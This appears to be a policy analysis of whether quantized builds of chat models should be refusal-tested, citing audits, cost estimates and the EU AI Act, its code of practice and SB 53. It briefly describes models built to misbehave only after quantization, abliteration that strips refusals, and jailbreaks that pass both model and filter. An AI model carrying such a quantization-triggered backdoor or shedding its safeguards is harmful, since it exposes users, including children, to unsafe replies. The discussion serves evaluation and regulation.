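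Ferrara (2026) argued in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* that an evaluation is valid only for the artifact tested. Developers often evaluate a model at full precision and then release a compressed build, so a certificate that doesn't state the precision may describe a model that users never run. Ferrara therefore wants evaluations to name the deployed configuration, which would take very little effort.

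A refusal test of one build gives some evidence about similar builds, and 8-bit weight-only builds have mostly behaved like their originals. But two 4-bit builds of the same model can shift in opposite directions, so the original's result is a weak guide to how any particular 4-bit build will refuse. That is reason enough to name the tested build and, where refusal matters, to test the one that ships.

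In Ferrara's *QuantiBias*, refusal stayed almost constant under compression while open-ended answers contained stereotypes. These results don't support requiring a refusal test. Ferrara asks for tests of long, open-ended answers in more than one language, and warns that if a law requires only "a safety evaluation", developers will choose the standard short tests. The reason to test refusal as well comes from the other audits, some of which found substantial losses of refusal.

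Ferrara's essay is probably wrong that precision labels understate compression by a factor of three to 14. Dividing 16 bits by the measured 5.24 and 1.13 bits per weight of the builds in *QuantiBias* gives the same range, so the figure probably describes the compression itself rather than errors in the labels. In llama.cpp, the labels overstate compression, and by much less, since a "4-bit" Q4_K_M file averages almost 5 bits. Recording the measured precision is still useful because the labels are inexact.

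Security is another reason to test the shipped file. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues built models that appear harmless at full precision and misbehave only after quantization.

### Objections to making the test a norm

Most 4-bit builds show little change in refusal, so most tests would find nothing. Suppose one build in 20 has a serious loss of refusals and the test detects 80% of those. With human labels, each bad build caught would cost about $10,000. With automated labels alone, it would cost about $330, though the automated judge's errors would cause some false alarms. The higher figure is reasonable for a model installed on millions of phones but not for a file that 50 people download. This is a good reason to expect less testing of builds with few users, and perhaps of 8-bit weight-only builds, but not to skip the test on a mass-market product, because nobody can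 yet predict which 4-bit builds will lose refusals.

A refusal test is worth running to protect ordinary users, even though it does little to stop a skilled person who wants a model without safeguards. People who have a model's weights can remove its refusals, and the abliterated Llama that Kharinaev and colleagues tested gave far more unsafe replies than any of their quantized builds that the linguists labelled. But most users of a phone app never edit its weights, and many couldn't. A child who asks a homework app how to hide an eating disorder gets whatever the shipped build produces.

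Third parties make many of the builds, and the original developer can't test files it has never seen. The simplest answer is to require the test from whoever puts a build into a product, since they choose the file, the runtime and the settings. The original developer could reduce the work by publishing test prompts with the 16-bit model's labelled replies. An app maker using the same settings would then need to run only the compressed build, which helps when the original model is too large for the app maker's hardware. Some prompts should stay private, because developers could otherwise tune their builds to pass the test.

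Some apps also have a separate filter that blocks harmful prompts or replies. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) list filtering and refusal training as separate examples of safety measures. *LiteLMGuard* (2025) proposes a lightweight on-device filter meant to protect small models against quantization vulnerabilities.

A filter reduces the damage from lost refusals but doesn't remove it. If a model complies with 10% of harmful requests and its filter blocks 80% of the harmful replies, 2% of the requests still get a harmful answer. If quantization doubles the model's compliance to 20%, that share doubles to 4%. The result could be worse if the same jailbreak gets past both the model and the filter. Developers who use a filter should therefore test it together with the model, and in its compressed form.

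A gate could also encourage over-refusal, leaving people with legitimate medical or security questions without answers. The gate's separate limit on over-refusal is meant to prevent this. For the same reason, published results should report over-refusal alongside refusal of harmful requests.

### What do current laws require?

The laws below set their thresholds by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By this estimate, training a model with 3 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would use about 1.8 × 10²³ operations.

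| Rules | Models covered | Treatment of modified versions |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic duties | General-purpose models, roughly those above 10²³ operations | The provider's own quantized version counts as the same model |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Models presumed to have the most advanced capabilities, above 10²⁵ operations | Assessment continues throughout the model's life |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier models, above 10²⁶ operations | A "substantially modified version" needs a public report |

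The EU's basic duties would apply to the example model, but it used only about 1/56 of the compute needed to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold and about 1/560 of the compute needed to reach SB 53's threshold.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) mention quantization and treat a model quantized by its own provider as part of the original model's life cycle. The provider must keep its technical documentation, including evaluation results, current throughout that cycle. Providers of models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this duty unless the model poses systemic risk. Even providers who aren't exempt have no explicit duty to test refusal in the quantized version.

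A third party who quantizes a small chat model will almost certainly not become its legal provider under the Act. Someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification significantly changes its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, and post-training quantization uses a tiny fraction of that. The test makes sense for deciding who should write training documentation, but it is a poor guide to refusal, which can change without further training. An app maker may still have separate duties under the Act's rules for AI systems.

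The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission enforces the general-purpose model duties from 2 August 2026 and can impose fines. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Google trained Gemini Nano by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. The guidelines list both distillation and quantisation as techniques that make it difficult to say where one model ends and another begins. If the larger model poses systemic risk, someone could argue that the phone model belongs to the same life cycle and that the same duties apply despite its size, but the guidelines don't settle this.

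For models with systemic risk, the code of practice comes closer to requiring a test. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. Samwald and colleagues define "model" to include widely used versions, and signatories must describe how the versions differ in their risks and safeguards. If a deliberate change to a model seriously undermines the case that its risks are acceptable, the signatory must complete a new assessment before releasing the change. Quantization that made a model largely stop refusing harmful requests could meet that condition, although the code doesn't mention quantization.

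The code also sets lighter requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains in capability. Quantization usually lowers these scores slightly, so most compressed builds would meet this condition. There must also be no known differences, including in safeguards, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk. A company that never tested refusal after quantization might not know of any difference, but published evidence that quantization can weaken refusal makes it harder to argue that the difference was unforeseeable.

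The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires developers to publish a transparency report before releasing a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also explain how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a report. The law leaves that decision largely to developers and doesn't mention quantization in these provisions. Its safety assessments concern catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so they wouldn't cover a phone model that starts writing phishing emails. The Legislature noted that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and that further legislation may then be needed.

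### What could a new rule reasonably require?

A disclosure rule would be the easiest requirement to defend. Anyone who advertises a safety result for a chat model would have to name the file, precision, runtime and settings used in the test, and state whether the shipped build is the same. This would add almost no work for a developer who has already run the evaluation, and regulators wouldn't have to choose a pass mark. App makers could also see when a result belongs to a different build.

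There is a reasonable case for going further with chat models that come installed on phones or that companies market to children. The companies that ship these models control the exact file and can afford the test, and users often can't choose a different build. A rule could require the developers of these models to test refusal and over-refusal on the shipped build and publish the results, again without a legal pass mark.

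A fixed pass mark would be premature. For one build of Mistral-7B in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, the keyword detector and the judge model gave refusal rates 65 points apart, so a build could pass or fail a minimum refusal rate depending on which one labelled the replies. Developers would have a reason to choose the most lenient judge. Before setting a pass mark, regulators would need a common set of prompts, a judge checked against human labels, and evidence that different laboratories get similar results from the same model file.
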